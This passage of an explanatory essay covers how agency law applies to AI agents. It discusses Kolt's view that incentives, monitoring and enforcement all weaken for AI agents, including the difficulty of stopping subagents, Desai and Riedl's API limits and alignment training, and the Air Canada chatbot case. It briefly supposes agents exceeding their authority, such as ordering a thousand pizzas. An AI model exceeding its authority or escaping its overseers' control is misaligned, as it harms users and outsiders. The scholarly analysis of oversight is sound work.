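Under the Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, which gives a human agent a good reason to choose carefully. An AI agent cannot bear that responsibility, so the principal loses this protection unless a company further up the chain accepts responsibility. The user should therefore state whether the AI agent may use subagents, which ones, and what information it may give them. Subagents also make the work more complicated to stop. Alan Chan and colleagues, whom Kolt cites, point out that a user who wants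 to prevent further harm may have to stop the subagents as well as the original agent.

### Why the law cannot deter an AI agent

In the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent. "Person" includes individuals, governments, and any organisation or other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. An AI agent is none of these. The definition of agency also requires the agent to consent to act for the principal, and it is unclear what consent would mean for software.

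Treating the AI agent as a tool has the benefit that its user cannot blame it. Rivers used similar reasoning when he called the chatbot part of the website. But older comparisons of electronic agents to typewriters or calculators, which Kolt quotes, no longer fit well, because an AI agent has to interpret instructions, such as what its user means by "urgent".

Kolt divides the ways of controlling agents into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and finds all three weaker with AI agents. The office shop case covered incentives. Enforcement normally means ending the relationship, imposing penalties or damaging the agent's reputation. A user can switch off an AI agent, but this doesn't discourage the next copy, and the agent has no money or career to lose. A court order can apply to the people and companies involved, but it changes the AI agent's behaviour only if they change the software.

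Monitoring is difficult partly because AI agents work fast. Kolt also cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price on why it is circular to ask people to supervise systems designed to outperform them. Other AI agents could do some of the monitoring, but people who trust those agents may check less themselves.

Applying agency law directly to AI agents could even make matters worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who notes that principals are less likely to be liable for the torts of agents they control less. A company might then reduce its liability by giving its AI agent more autonomy. Kolt instead proposes new measures for AI agents, including identifiers that show when an agent is involved, logs of its actions, access for outside auditors, and liability for the companies and people behind the agent.

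### Agency law as a specification for software

Desai and Riedl agree that agency law does not apply directly to AI agents and that its remedies fail. They instead treat the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for ways to satisfy it in software. If the purpose of a penalty is to stop an agent from exceeding its authority, a program that rejects the unauthorised action achieves this without deterrence. They criticise Kolt for judging AI agents by remedies designed for people, and think his proposals give engineers too little to build from.

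Desai and Riedl's first tool is the application programming interface, or API, which defines the requests that one program will accept from another. Online shops already use APIs to handle purchases by customers they never meet. Desai and Riedl discuss the fear that an AI agent might order a thousand pizzas. A restaurant's API could limit each order to 20 pizzas and require the user's bank to approve the payment. The thousand-pizza order would then fail, whatever led the agent to place it.

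API limits work well against actions that a program can recognise as unauthorised, but less well against actions that are permitted but wrong, such as ordering two pizzas to an old address. They also depend on whoever runs the API. A restaurant has reason to reject an order for a thousand pizzas, but may have no reason to protect the customer from overpaying. A platform can also use the same technology to block AI agents altogether.

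For the remaining problems, Desai and Riedl rely on alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves. They find that computer scientists' theory of agents lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest, and propose adding these to the training. They also want AI agents to explain their actions in ways that help users prevent or reverse mistakes. Agency law protects outsiders as well as principals, and Desai and Riedl argue that computer scientists and legal scholars, including Kolt, have given this too little attention.

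Moffatt was one of those outsiders, and the case is a hard test for both approaches. The chatbot only gave an answer, so there was no action for an API to refuse, and a loyal disposition would not have helped if the chatbot lacked the right rule. Air Canada could have limited the chatbot to displaying the text of its bereavement page, which would have prevented this mistake but made the chatbot little more than a search box. If the chatbot was to answer in its own words, someone had to check its answers against the airline's policies. The ruling gave Air Canada a reason to pay for such checks, although an award of $812.02 is a weak incentive unless many other passengers make the same claim.
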